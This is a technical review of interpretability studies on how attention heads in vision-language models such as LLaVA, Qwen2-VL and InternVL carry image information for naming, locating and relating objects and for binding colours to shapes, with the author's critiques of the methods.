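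These are percentages of the logit that the reduced set of heads produces, which is only slightly more than 80 per cent of the full logit. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the three tokens therefore account for at least 78 per cent of the full logit. The ablated heads may bring further copies to the question tokens, like those Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-4B.

When the model names an object, image information seems to reach the final token mainly by two routes, directly and through the template tokens. The template route may account for some of the answers that stayed correct when Neo and colleagues blocked only the final token from attending to the object. In their prompts, the tokens for "ASSISTANT" and the colon came before the final token and could still attend to the object. Kim and colleagues suggest that the content of the question reaches these tokens first and then guides what they take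 from the image. This fits the results, but they inferred the order from where the image information arrives and did not measure it.

The use of averages may also explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B still named objects here, but not in Salazar and colleagues' knockout of its question tokens. An average still supplies general image information, which a knockout removes. The tasks and images also differed, so comparing the two interventions on the same questions would give better evidence.

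Kim and colleagues also applied the regression to the image tokens in the LLaVA models. Only a few of the tokens covering the object had large coefficients, and so did some background tokens.

### Do these results contradict sparse mediation?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues concluded from single-head patching that a handful of heads mediate nearly all of an object's effect through "low-redundancy pathways". Liu and colleagues also found that few heads had high mediation fractions. But Kim and colleagues found that single heads hardly mattered and that many heads could support the answer.

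Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of intervention. When either of two heads alone can supply the object information, patching one head's output into a run without the object restores the answer, but ablating one head in a normal run leaves the answer unchanged. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

High mediation fractions are also poor evidence of low redundancy, since heads that carry the same information can all have high fractions. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' group ablations show that some heads matter far more than others. But zeroing a head also removes its contribution to text processing, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how many heads carry image information.

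The tasks differ too. For classification, the patching experiments used the yes-or-no question "Is there a {class} in the image?" Fewer heads may be enough to answer it, because it already contains the object's name, which Kim and colleagues' models had to produce. The patching experiments also counted heads that move information between image tokens, which Kim and colleagues' method leaves out.

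Results on other tasks don't favour one side:

- *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that masking the 20 top-ranked heads caused large drops in accuracy at locating described objects in eleven models, while masking 20 random heads had little effect.
- Baek, Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, found that many heads become active when models read text in images.
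- *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines conflicts between an image and what a model has learned about the world. Ablating a small set of heads disrupted 68 to 96 per cent of answers based on prior knowledge but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of those based on the image. That set is evidently not what carries the image to the answer.

A linear regression can also make the image-carrying heads look fewer than they are. If two heads have an effect only together and 75 per cent of heads are ablated, each head's partner is intact in a quarter of the runs, so each coefficient is about a quarter of the joint effect. For three heads that need one another, it is about a sixteenth. Head attribution could therefore miss groups of cooperating heads, even though it is good at finding redundant ones.

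It is unclear how much interactions between heads matter in practice. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a method that estimates these interactions as well as the effects of individual heads. In the text model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it chose better heads to keep than a linear fit did, and interactions mattered more in deeper layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a linear method is enough to find the main heads for a task. On mathematics questions in Llama 3.1 8B, its method did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer runs. However, ProxySPEX had only 500 runs for a search that originally used 5,000, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better with a full budget.

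For naming the main object, the evidence suggests that many heads carry the image information, but some matter far more than others and there is considerable redundancy among them. Single-head patching supports the unequal importance but not the claim that redundancy is low. One could test that claim by asking the same yes-or-no question, replacing only what the heads with the highest fractions read from the image, and measuring how much of the answer the other heads still produce.

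## Whether different visual tasks use the same heads

Kim and colleagues looked for the heads that help a model name the main object in a photograph. Models might use the same heads or different ones to locate an object or describe its position relative to another. Two studies from 2026 compared pairs of tasks within the same models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared classification (which objects are in the image) with localization (the coordinates of a box around one object). Liu and colleagues compared localization with spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another.

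### Two studies with one design

| | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Classification, localization | Localization, spatial relations |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, InternVL-3.5-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Photographs | 1,720 everyday scenes from COCO | 614 staged scenes with two objects, from a benchmark called What's Up |
| Pairs with the object removed, for patching | 50 | Up to 50 |
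| Accuracy measured after zeroing heads | Localization | Localization and relations |

Both studies score a predicted box by its overlap with the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The localization score is the average success rate at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, so it passes only the 0.5 threshold. If it is shifted by two fifths, the overlap is 0.43 and it fails all three, although it still covers more than half of the object.

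Both studies began by replacing image tokens, then moved from layer knockouts to patching single heads and zeroing the top-ranked ones.

The layer knockouts suggested that the tasks share some processing. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, classification and localization both got worse when the text positions could not attend to the object in certain layers. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked only one layer at a time, however, localization still fell sharply in some layers, while classification stayed largely stable. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking layers 16 to 19 harmed localization most but left answers about relations comparatively stable. Qwen2.5-VL's localization was most sensitive to blocking layers 16 to 23, whereas blocking several groups of early and middle layers affected its answers about relations.

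Patching allows a comparison of individual heads, but it required simpler questions. For classification, Schaumlöffel and colleagues normally asked the model to list every object in the image. The order of such a list is arbitrary, which made the loss on any one object too noisy. For patching, they instead asked "Is there a {class} in the image?" The models answered yes for 56 to 70 per cent of the images from which the object had been removed. If the 50 pairs include such cases, their small loss gaps make the fractions for classification less reliable than those for localization.

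### Object tokens as a container

The tasks also differ in what they need from the image tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token, which cut localization in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 35.3 to 5.9 per cent and classification from 58.1 to 19.4 per cent. Replacing a similar number of random tokens had little effect. When they replaced only the object tokens inside the outermost ring, localization fell by less than 4 points in all three models.

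They then enlarged objects by copying random tokens from inside each object into the ring around it. The copies put parts of the object in the wrong places, such as an eye below the mouth, but the predicted boxes grew to include them. The researchers concluded that the object's tokens work as a container, meaning that the box follows the area where those tokens occur and their arrangement within it matters little.

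Shuffling the tokens tests the same idea:

| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization, normal order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Localization, object tokens shuffled | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Localization, all image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Classification, normal order | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Classification, all image tokens shuffled | 62.4 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

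The two LLaVA models behave as the container account predicts. InternVL-3.5 loses almost half of its localization accuracy when the object's tokens are shuffled, so their arrangement matters in that model. Unlike the LLaVA models, InternVL receives the image twice, as a small overview and as enlarged tiles. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered localization accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points for the tiles. Shuffling the tokens in only the overview or only the tiles would show which arrangement the model needs.

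Classification hardly changes even when every image token is in the wrong position. It depends on the object's features, while localization also depends on the tokens' positions. This difference is a reason to expect that at least some heads serve only one of the tasks.

### Shared heads compared with chance

Both studies ranked all heads by their average mediation fraction on each task and counted how many were in the top ten for both tasks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found two shared heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Liu and colleagues found three in LLaVA-1.5-13B and two each in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL. Both studies concluded that the tasks rely on largely different heads.

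Whether an overlap is small depends on how large it would be by chance. If two rankings have nothing to do with each other, each of the top $k$ heads in one has a chance of $k/N$ of being among the top $k$ of the other, where $N$ is the number of heads in the model. The expected overlap is therefore

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

Neither paper gives this figure. The last column below is separate arithmetic, based on the number of heads in each backbone:

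| Tasks | Model | Heads | Shared among the top 50 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and localization | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Classification and localization | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Classification and localization | InternVL-3.5-8B | 1,152 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Localization and relations | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Localization and relations | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | 3 | 1.6 |
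| Localization and relations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 784 | 3 | 3.2 |

Classification and localization share seven to ten times as many heads as chance would produce. Most of the top 50 heads for each task still differ, but "largely distinct" understates the overlap. Localization and relations clearly share more heads than expected by chance only in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where they have seven in common. Unrelated rankings would share at least that many about 1 per cent of the time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B the two tasks share three heads, and unrelated rankings would share three or more about a fifth of the time. The overlap in Qwen2.5-VL is what chance predicts.

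The overlap among the top ten heads is harder to explain by chance. The expected overlap is only about 0.1 heads, and two or more shared heads would occur by chance in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Localization and relations therefore seem to share a few of their strongest heads but few others. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the three heads shared among the top ten are the only ones shared among the top 50. InternVL's single shared head is weaker evidence, because at least one would be shared by chance about one time in twelve.

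These comparisons assume that every head in the network is equally likely to rank high, which overstates the evidence for shared heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that most of the non-zero fractions in LLaVA were in layers 11 to 16 for both tasks. These six layers contain 192 heads in the 7B model. If both lists of 50 heads came entirely from these layers, we would expect an overlap of 50 × 50 / 192 ≈ 13 by chance. The observed overlap of 20 is still higher than chance, but by much less than when all layers are counted. For InternVL's layers 16 to 22, the same calculation gives 11, compared with 18 observed. Much of the overlap may therefore occur only because both tasks depend on the same layers.

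A low overlap can also result from noisy rankings. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that 85 of the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were the same for two datasets, but the overlap fell to about a third for lists of three to eight heads. The paper scored heads differently, but its results show that short lists can disagree even when longer ones largely match. One could check for noise by splitting the 50 image pairs in half, ranking the heads on each half for the same task, and counting the overlap. If two rankings for localization shared only ten of their top 50 heads, an overlap of three with relations would be far less striking. This check matters most for Qwen2.5-VL, where the localization effects were weak and spread over many heads.

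Removing the object can instead make tasks look more alike, because a head that signals only that there is a dog could get a high fraction on all three tasks. Moving the dog instead of painting it out would leave that signal unchanged and identify the heads that carry its position.

### Negative mediation fractions

The heads with negative fractions in both studies may still be useful in normal runs. For example, a head's output might cause a head in a later layer to attend to the image patch in row 10, column 5, where the dog's face is. In the image without the dog, that patch shows the floor. Copying the output into the run on that image then makes the later head attend to the floor, and "dog" becomes less likely.

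Such heads complicate the rankings, because positive and negative values can cancel out. A head with a fraction of 0.4 on half of the pairs and −0.4 on the other half averages zero, so it would look unimportant in a ranking by average fraction even though its output affects the answer on every pair. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their control group by choosing the heads with the smallest average absolute fractions. Heads with a negative average fraction also can't appear in the top 50 for either task, so the overlap counts leave out any that both tasks use.

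### Comparisons across more tasks

Other studies suggest that the content of the images matters too. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), the heads selected in LLaVA for two digit datasets overlapped substantially, as did those for two datasets of aerial and satellite images. Intervening on heads selected for one dataset also tended to reduce accuracy on a related one. All of these datasets involved classification, so heads can differ within a single task. A comparison between tasks should therefore use the same objects for both, as the two main studies did. *V-SEAM* (2025) reports that in InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, some heads were among the most helpful for several kinds of questions, including ones about animals, vehicles and materials.

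Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They divided 1,409 questions into 5,744 smaller steps and assigned each step to one of eight functions, including recognising basic features such as colour, recognising objects, and arithmetic. For each head, they trained classifiers to predict a step's function from the head's output. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18 per cent of the heads they selected served more than one function.

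If this count uses the top 10 per cent of heads for each function, as the ablations do, it is lower than chance, since eight unrelated rankings would place about 33 per cent of the selected heads in more than one group. But the method favours specialised heads, because each classifier had to distinguish one function from the other seven. A head that brings the same image information into every step would not help with that, so it could be essential to all eight functions and still not be selected.

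The ablations also gave mixed results outside the original dataset. The researchers suppressed the heads for recognising objects and scenes and tested the models on OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but changed by no more than 3 points in the other five models. Heads that a classifier associates with object recognition are therefore not always necessary for a task that involves it.

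Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared question answering, text reading, captioning and image retrieval in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same images for all four tasks. They found that feed-forward neurons shared between tasks mattered more than those specific to one task, particularly if question answering was among the tasks that shared them. These neurons process what the heads deliver, so the result doesn't show that shared heads also matter more.

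Shared and setting-specific heads are difficult to compare because the groups differ in size. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* divided top-100 lists of heads into these two types. Removing the specific heads did no more harm than removing random heads from the same layers. However, the specific groups contained only 9 to 65 heads, while the shared groups contained 35 to 91. When the paper tested equally small groups of shared heads, it found no effect for those either. The specific heads may therefore be just as necessary as the shared ones, but too few for the test to detect an effect.

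### Does the model identify an object before locating it?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that the model first identifies an object and then determines its extent. Their argument from the ablations has four steps:

1. The heads with the highest fractions on the question "Is there a {class} in the image?" identify the object.
2. Zeroing these heads reduces localization accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of heads with fractions near zero.
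3. Few of them are among the heads that matter most for localization.
4. Localization therefore depends on the result of identification, which must come first.

The overlap counts weaken the third step. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, zeroing the top 50 classification heads also removes 20 of the top 50 localization heads, which would probably impair localization even if it didn't depend on identification. Zeroing only the other 30 classification heads would distinguish between the two explanations.

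General damage could also explain part of the drop. Almost any disturbance seems to hurt localization more than classification, perhaps because localization requires the model to get several numbers right. When the researchers replaced a random 48 per cent of InternVL's image tokens, localization fell from 72.6 to 59.0 per cent, while classification fell from 83.3 to 81.7. Removing many heads can also cause general damage. Jiang, Ma and colleagues found that suppressing up to 10 per cent of heads at random had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but performance declined sharply beyond 25 per cent.

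Zeroing the control heads had only a slight effect, so general damage to the model is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, randomly chosen heads from the same layers as the tested heads would be a fairer control. Wang and colleagues note that replacing heads' outputs with an average would also disturb the model less than zeroing them.

Even if the damage is specific to identification, the ablations don't show which task comes first. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured only localization accuracy, so it is unknown whether zeroing the localization heads would harm classification just as much. If it did, the same reasoning would put localization first. Both tasks might instead depend on earlier processing that finds the dog's tokens, with neither using the other's result.

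Liu and colleagues found that zeroing the localization heads in their models strongly reduced accuracy on spatial relations. By the argument above, this would mean that a model must locate an object precisely before it can judge a relation, but their token experiments show that a model can still judge relations when precise localization fails. They attribute the effect of the ablation to object information that both tasks use. This explanation would apply equally well to classification and localization.

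The knockouts offer some support for a sequence, because both tasks needed the early layers and localization also needed later ones. But the same pattern would appear if locating an object simply took more processing than recognising it. Jiang, Ma and colleagues reported a similar hierarchy, in which suppressing heads for earlier functions harmed later steps such as inference. In that experiment, though, the prompt for each later step included the model's answers to earlier ones, so a wrong answer could cause later errors even if the heads did not depend on each other.

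A more direct test would be to patch the classification heads' outputs into a run without the object and let the localization heads recompute theirs. If the correct box reappeared, the researchers could repeat the patch while holding the localization heads at the outputs they had without the object. If the box disappeared again, the effect of the classification heads must have passed through the localization heads. This would be much stronger evidence that the two groups work in sequence than ablating them separately.

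### Relations without precise boxes

The strongest evidence that relations don't require precise boxes comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Liu and colleagues replaced tokens on and around one of the two objects, called the target, and asked for both its box and its relation to the other object:

| Tokens replaced | Target localization | Relation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Inside of the target | 84.6% | 95.9% |
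| Whole target | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target and one ring around it | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| As many random tokens as in the row above | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Replacing the whole target lowered the model's localization score by 65 points but its relation accuracy by only 1.3 points. Replacing the other object, called the reference, had a similar effect. Relation accuracy fell more clearly when the replaced area extended beyond the object, and the random control rules out the number of replaced tokens as the main reason. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model needs a rough layout of the objects to judge relations, but not their exact boundaries.

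Information about the rough layout could remain for several reasons. The box thresholds are strict, so a prediction can fail all of them and still be on the correct side of the other object. The average tokens may mark where something is missing. The researchers also replaced only one object at a time, so the model could infer the target's position from the remaining object. If these staged photographs usually place the two objects on opposite sides, a reference object on the right makes it likely that the target is on the left. Replacing both objects at once would test this explanation.

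There is also direct evidence that the background contains the layout. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They swapped the image tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from a second image, chosen to change the position information but not the colours. This alone did not reliably change the answer, but when they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the answer changed to the colour on the opposite side. The vision encoder had evidently spread information about the order of the squares into the background.

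This could explain why replacing an object's own tokens hurts performance on relations so little. It would also fit the larger drop after Liu and colleagues extended the replaced area. Cui and colleagues found the pattern in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They did not test LLaVA, whose encoder may distribute positions differently.

The knockouts gave different results from the token experiments, but the two interventions also leave different information available to the text. When Liu and colleagues blocked the text positions from reading the objects' tokens in every layer, relation accuracy fell towards chance in LLaVA-1.5-13B and dropped considerably in Qwen2.5-VL. A knockout like this prevents the text from reading those positions at all. After a token is replaced at the input, the backbone can still write information from other image tokens into its position, and the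 text can read the result. Similarly, when Cui and colleagues removed the order of the squares from the image tokens, the backbone partly rebuilt it at the squares' positions in its middle layers, although accuracy still dropped substantially.

Because of such repairs, the high relation accuracy shows only that Qwen2.5-VL can judge a relation without a precise box. As with Salazar and colleagues' knockouts, the model may work differently in a normal run. It may use precise positions when they are available.

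The LLaVA models add much less support. Before any tokens were replaced, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 24.8 per cent of the relation questions correctly, which is about the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy stayed at that level after the replacements because it was already at chance. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 40.2 per cent, so it can do the task to some extent, but even large changes in how it uses the image would change its score only modestly.

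The same weakness affects the head rankings for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For patching, Liu and colleagues turned the relation into a yes-or-no question and kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly with the object and did worse without it. A model that ignores the relation and answers yes whenever the object is present could also produce such pairs. The heads that rank highest for relations may therefore only signal that the object is present. This might be why LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model with no measurable ability to judge relations, shares more of its top 50 heads between the two tasks than the other models do.

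## Heads that find an object and then fetch its features

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports three groups of heads that together describe an object in a picture of coloured shapes. Some of these heads locate the object, and others use that location to retrieve its colour. This case is better specified than experiments that ablate the heads for one task and find that another task suffers, which don't show whether the two sets of heads work in sequence.

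### The binding problem

Suppose an image contains a red square and a blue circle. A model that kept only a list of features would store "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". It would store the same list for a blue square and a red circle, so it couldn't tell what colour the square is. Researchers call the difficulty of keeping each colour with its shape the binding problem.

Text models seem to use tags to track which attribute belongs to which thing. Feng and Steinhardt found that a language model adds matching vectors to the tokens for a thing and for its attribute, and that changing these vectors makes the model mismatch things and attributes. The tags are content-independent, meaning they mark what belongs together without carrying any information about what it is.

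In an image, location can serve the same purpose, because the square's colour and shape are in the same place. The researchers call this kind of tag a position ID. The ID for the left side of the image would be the same whether a red square or a green star is there.

### From words to location to colour

The models had to complete a description that left out one object. Suppose the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the proposed circuit has three steps:

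1. Mainly in layers 12 to 16, ID retrieval heads act at the words "red square". They match the words to the image tokens that show the square and bring back its location, "left".
2. Mainly in layers 18 and 19, ID selection heads act at the final token. They use the location stored at the words to work out which one remains, "right".
3. Mainly in layers 20 to 27, feature retrieval heads, also at the final token, use "right" to find the matching image tokens and bring back "blue".

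The location therefore reaches the final token through the text, while the colour comes directly from the image, so a single answer can depend on both routes.

The researchers first looked for these steps in the residual stream. At the words describing an object, its location was clearest in layers 14 to 17. At the final token, the missing object's location was clearest in layers 18 to 21 and its features in layers 23 to 26. This shows only that the information can be decoded in that order, so they used activation patching to find the heads responsible.

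### Image pairs that separate location from colour

Each group of heads needed its own combination of a second image and a place to patch:

| Heads | Second image | Patched at | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The square and circle swap places | The words for the square | "red" |
| ID selection | The square and circle swap places | The final token | "red" |
| Feature retrieval | A green triangle replaces the circle | The final token | "green" |

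When the objects swap places, the blue circle is on the left, but the answer is still "blue". Patching a head that carries only the colour therefore does not change the answer. If a head carries the location, patching it puts "left" into the run on the original image, where the red square is on the left. The later heads should then fetch "red", so the model would describe the red square again.

When a green triangle replaces the circle, the missing object is on the right in both images, so heads that carry only its location produce the same output for both. Only heads that carry the object's features can change the answer to "green".

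The mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the predicted answer $a^*$ and away from the original answer $a$. If $\ell$ stands for the logits before patching and $\ell'$ for those afterwards, then

$$s = (\ell'_{a^*} - \ell'_{a}) - (\ell_{a^*} - \ell_{a})$$

For example, suppose "blue" has a logit of 12 and "red" a logit of 8. If patching one head changes them to 11 and 10, the score is (10 − 11) − (8 − 12) = 3, although the model still answers "blue". The score is in logits, while a mediation fraction is a share of a gap, so the two can't be compared. Like other logit differences, the score can rise when a patch only damages the model. If both logits ended up at 9, the score would be 4 even if no new location had reached the final token.

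The researchers averaged the scores over 50 pairs for each condition and tested seven models, including LLaVA-1.5 and several versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The layer ranges above are for Qwen2-VL.

The location patches also give evidence that later heads depend on earlier ones, which the ablations of classification and localization heads could not. The inserted output doesn't need to contain "red", because the model can fetch that colour from the original image. So the later heads must be using the location that the earlier heads supplied.

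Cui and colleagues found the same order at the final token with a different task. The first image had a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question asked for the colour on the left. In the second image, the square asked about was black and on the right. They copied the whole stream at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed "red" when they copied at layers up to 19. Copying at layers 20 to 22 changed it to "blue", the colour on the right of the first image, and copying from layer 23 onward changed it to "black". The final token evidently held a location first and a colour later. The pattern recurred in all five models they tested, but the experiment shows only which layers are involved, not which heads.

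### Changing the location in the keys

If feature retrieval heads find their target by location, changing the location signal in the image tokens' keys should send them to the wrong object. The first version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, from June 2025, includes this test on Qwen2-VL-7B. The images had four objects in a two-by-two grid, and the model had to name the colour of one of them. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at locations A and B over many images:

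$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A]$$

When the objects vary from image to image, their colours and shapes largely average out, leaving mostly the difference in location. The researchers then added $D_{A \to B}$ to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. From layer 21 onwards, this made the model name the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of locations. It worked far less well in earlier layers.

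It also worked less well when applied to all layers at once, even though these include the effective ones. The altered keys in earlier layers may have disturbed the choice of location.

A similar change to the values in layers 5 to 15 also affected the answers. This fits the proposal that early heads pass on an object's location and late heads use location to select where to read.

### When objects share features

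Models make more mistakes when many objects share colours or shapes. A description such as "red square" then partly matches several objects, which could make the right location harder to retrieve. In Qwen2-VL-7B, location was less clear in the stream for such images, both at the words describing objects and at the final token.

To test whether this causes the errors, the researchers replaced the final token's stream at layer 18. The replacement was an average over images with more distinct objects in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy at naming the missing object changed as follows:

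| Grid | More distinct objects | Many shared features | Many shared features, stream replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement closed about half of the gap in both grids. But it also gave the model the correct location, which would help regardless of what caused the mistake. A better control would use an average over other images with shared features and the same target location. If that helped as much, weak position IDs would be a less convincing explanation. Even with the correct location, the model failed on 30 per cent of the larger grids. Some errors probably arise when the late heads fetch the features, or because the average is a poor substitute for a normal stream.

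### Locations in the words and in the image

Two studies of spatial reasoning disagree about where in the model information about an object's location matters most. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that models attach this information to the words for objects. Cui and colleagues traced it mainly to the vision encoder, which spreads it across the image tokens.

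Kang and colleagues asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about photographs and their mirror images. They then copied parts of the residual stream from the mirrored run into the original run. Copying the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and copying all the text tokens changed it in later layers. Copying only the tokens for the two object words changed it in a narrow band of middle layers.

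To isolate the location, they placed objects in a grid of 4 × 4 cells and recorded the stream $\phi^{(o)}(i,j)$ at the word for object $o$. They subtracted the object's average over all cells, then averaged the remainders over $N$ objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi^{(o_n)}(i,j) - \bar\phi^{(o_n)}\right]$$

Suppose the stream at "dog" is (5, 1) when the dog is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right. Subtracting the average, (5, 2), leaves (0, −1) for left and (0, 1) for right. If "cat" leaves the same remainders, they describe the location independently of the animal. Kang and colleagues call these remainders spatial IDs.

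Kang and colleagues then added spatial IDs to the object words to try to make eleven models reverse their answers. The median reversal rate was 64.6 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for random vectors of the same length. The direction of the vector clearly matters, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Each added vector was five times as long as the stream at that word, far beyond a normal signal. They also chose the three layers where spatial IDs worked best and tested the random vectors in those same layers, which favours the spatial IDs.

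The intervention also worked on words other than the object words. In a 7B Qwen model, adding the IDs to the object words reversed 72 per cent of answers, while adding them to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48 per cent. Kang and colleagues attribute the second result to attention, which mixes information between neighbouring words.

One of their experiments addresses the binding problem, using pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but their colours changed. In their example, copying the stream at an object's name had no effect, but copying it at the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. They concluded that a colour word stores the location of that colour, which the model matches to the location of the object. The colour word could instead store the name of the object that has the colour, since the experiment changes both the colour's location and the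 object that has it.

Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square, which the question doesn't name. To measure what the encoder contributes, they replaced each square's tokens with tokens from an image containing only a square of the same colour, placed in the middle, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent for squares and from 100 to 43 per cent for pictures of objects, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The model's backbone rebuilt some of the order in layers 11 to 20. Pixtral-12B was an exception, in that its backbone seems to build the order itself in layers 8 to 17, with little help from the encoder. The model answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly.

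The two accounts agree that the model represents location separately from objects, that it can combine a location with different objects, and that changing the location representation changes the answer. They also fit together as parts of one process. The encoder writes location into the image tokens, and heads in the backbone copy it to the text tokens that name objects. For a left-or-right question about two named objects, those text tokens hold enough information to answer. For a question about the colour of an unnamed square, the final token has to get the colour from the image tokens, as in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. None of the three studies traces this whole process in one experiment.

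The accounts are harder to reconcile on which image tokens supply the location. In a simplified derivation, Kang and colleagues assume that a head at the object's word attends only to the patch $p^*$ that shows the object. If each image token is the sum of its content $s_p$ and a location term $P\psi(p)$, subtracting the average over locations removes the content:

$$\Delta(p^*) \approx W_O W_V P\left(\psi(p^*) - \bar\psi\right)$$

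The spatial ID is then the location part of one image token after it passes through the head's value and output matrices. Cui and colleagues found that swapping the objects' tokens reliably changed the answer only when they also swapped the background around the squares. If the derivation described the whole mechanism, swapping the objects' tokens alone should have been enough. The heads may therefore read a wider area than the derivation includes, or the backbone may restore an object's location from its surroundings before the heads read it.

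### Heads with labels from cognitive science

The study by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, whose classifiers linked heads to eight functions, covers much more varied questions. The researchers drew the functions from cognitive science. GPT-4.1, a commercial language model, split the questions into steps and labelled each step with a function, then three annotators checked the steps and corrected the labels. A step that involved several functions, such as recognising objects and counting them, received only the label for the dominant one.

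To see whether the functions form a hierarchy, the researchers masked heads for five supposedly more basic functions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by shrinking their outputs to almost nothing. They then tested later steps that the model had originally answered correctly:

| Masked heads | Maths | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision, such as colour | 27.3% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| High-level vision, such as objects | 34.0% | 64.3% | 54.0% |
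| Recall of visual knowledge | 50.0% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Recall of knowledge from language | 16.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Extracting information from text | 22.2% | 57.9% | 51.6% |
| Random heads (separate test) | 65.9% | 63.4% | 85.3% |

Without an intervention, every score would be 100 per cent. The random-head results come from another experiment in the same study, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that masking the heads for basic functions damages maths and inference more than masking random heads does. For decision-making, masking random heads did about as much harm, so the decision-making column gives little support to a hierarchy. Some of the harm may also have spread through the model's earlier answers.

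Some of the apparent modules may be artifacts of the labels. A classifier trained to separate eight categories will rank some heads above others whatever the categories are, and the top-ranked heads can look like specialists. The classifiers used head outputs from the answer's most informative words. A maths answer is often a number, while an answer about low-level vision may be a colour, so a head could score well by reflecting the kind of word the model is writing. The researchers found no systematic differences in the wording or length of the questions, but the answers may still differ.

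The classifiers also received the average output of all heads in the layer, so a head could score well partly because of the other heads. The map of important heads changed noticeably when the prompt left out the main question or the earlier steps. A useful check would be to sort the same steps in a different way, such as by source dataset, and see whether equally convincing "modules" appear.

The labels do carry some information about what the heads do, because masking the heads labeled for a function generally harmed that function more than masking the heads labeled for another. But a drop in accuracy is a much less specific result than the one in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. The labels in that paper also come from the researchers, but they predict which wrong answer the model should give after each patch.

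### How distinct the stages are

For pictures of simple shapes, the evidence supports the view that heads compute an object's location before they retrieve its colour. It is less clear that the heads fall into three distinct groups. The first version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* placed the heads that compute the missing object's location in layers 18 to 21 and the feature retrieval heads in layers 21 to 27, so the two groups overlapped at layer 21. The published version places the first group in layers 18 and 19 and the second in layers 20 to 27.

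Heads within a group also behave differently. Some heads that seemed to match words to objects attended to the object that the words described. Head 14 in layer 17 mostly attended to the next object in reading order, from left to right and top to bottom. Head 22 in layer 19 attended to the first object that the prompt hadn't yet mentioned, which looks more like selecting the next location than retrieving the current one. When Qwen2-VL-7B could list four objects in a regular grid in any order, it always started at the top left and followed reading order.

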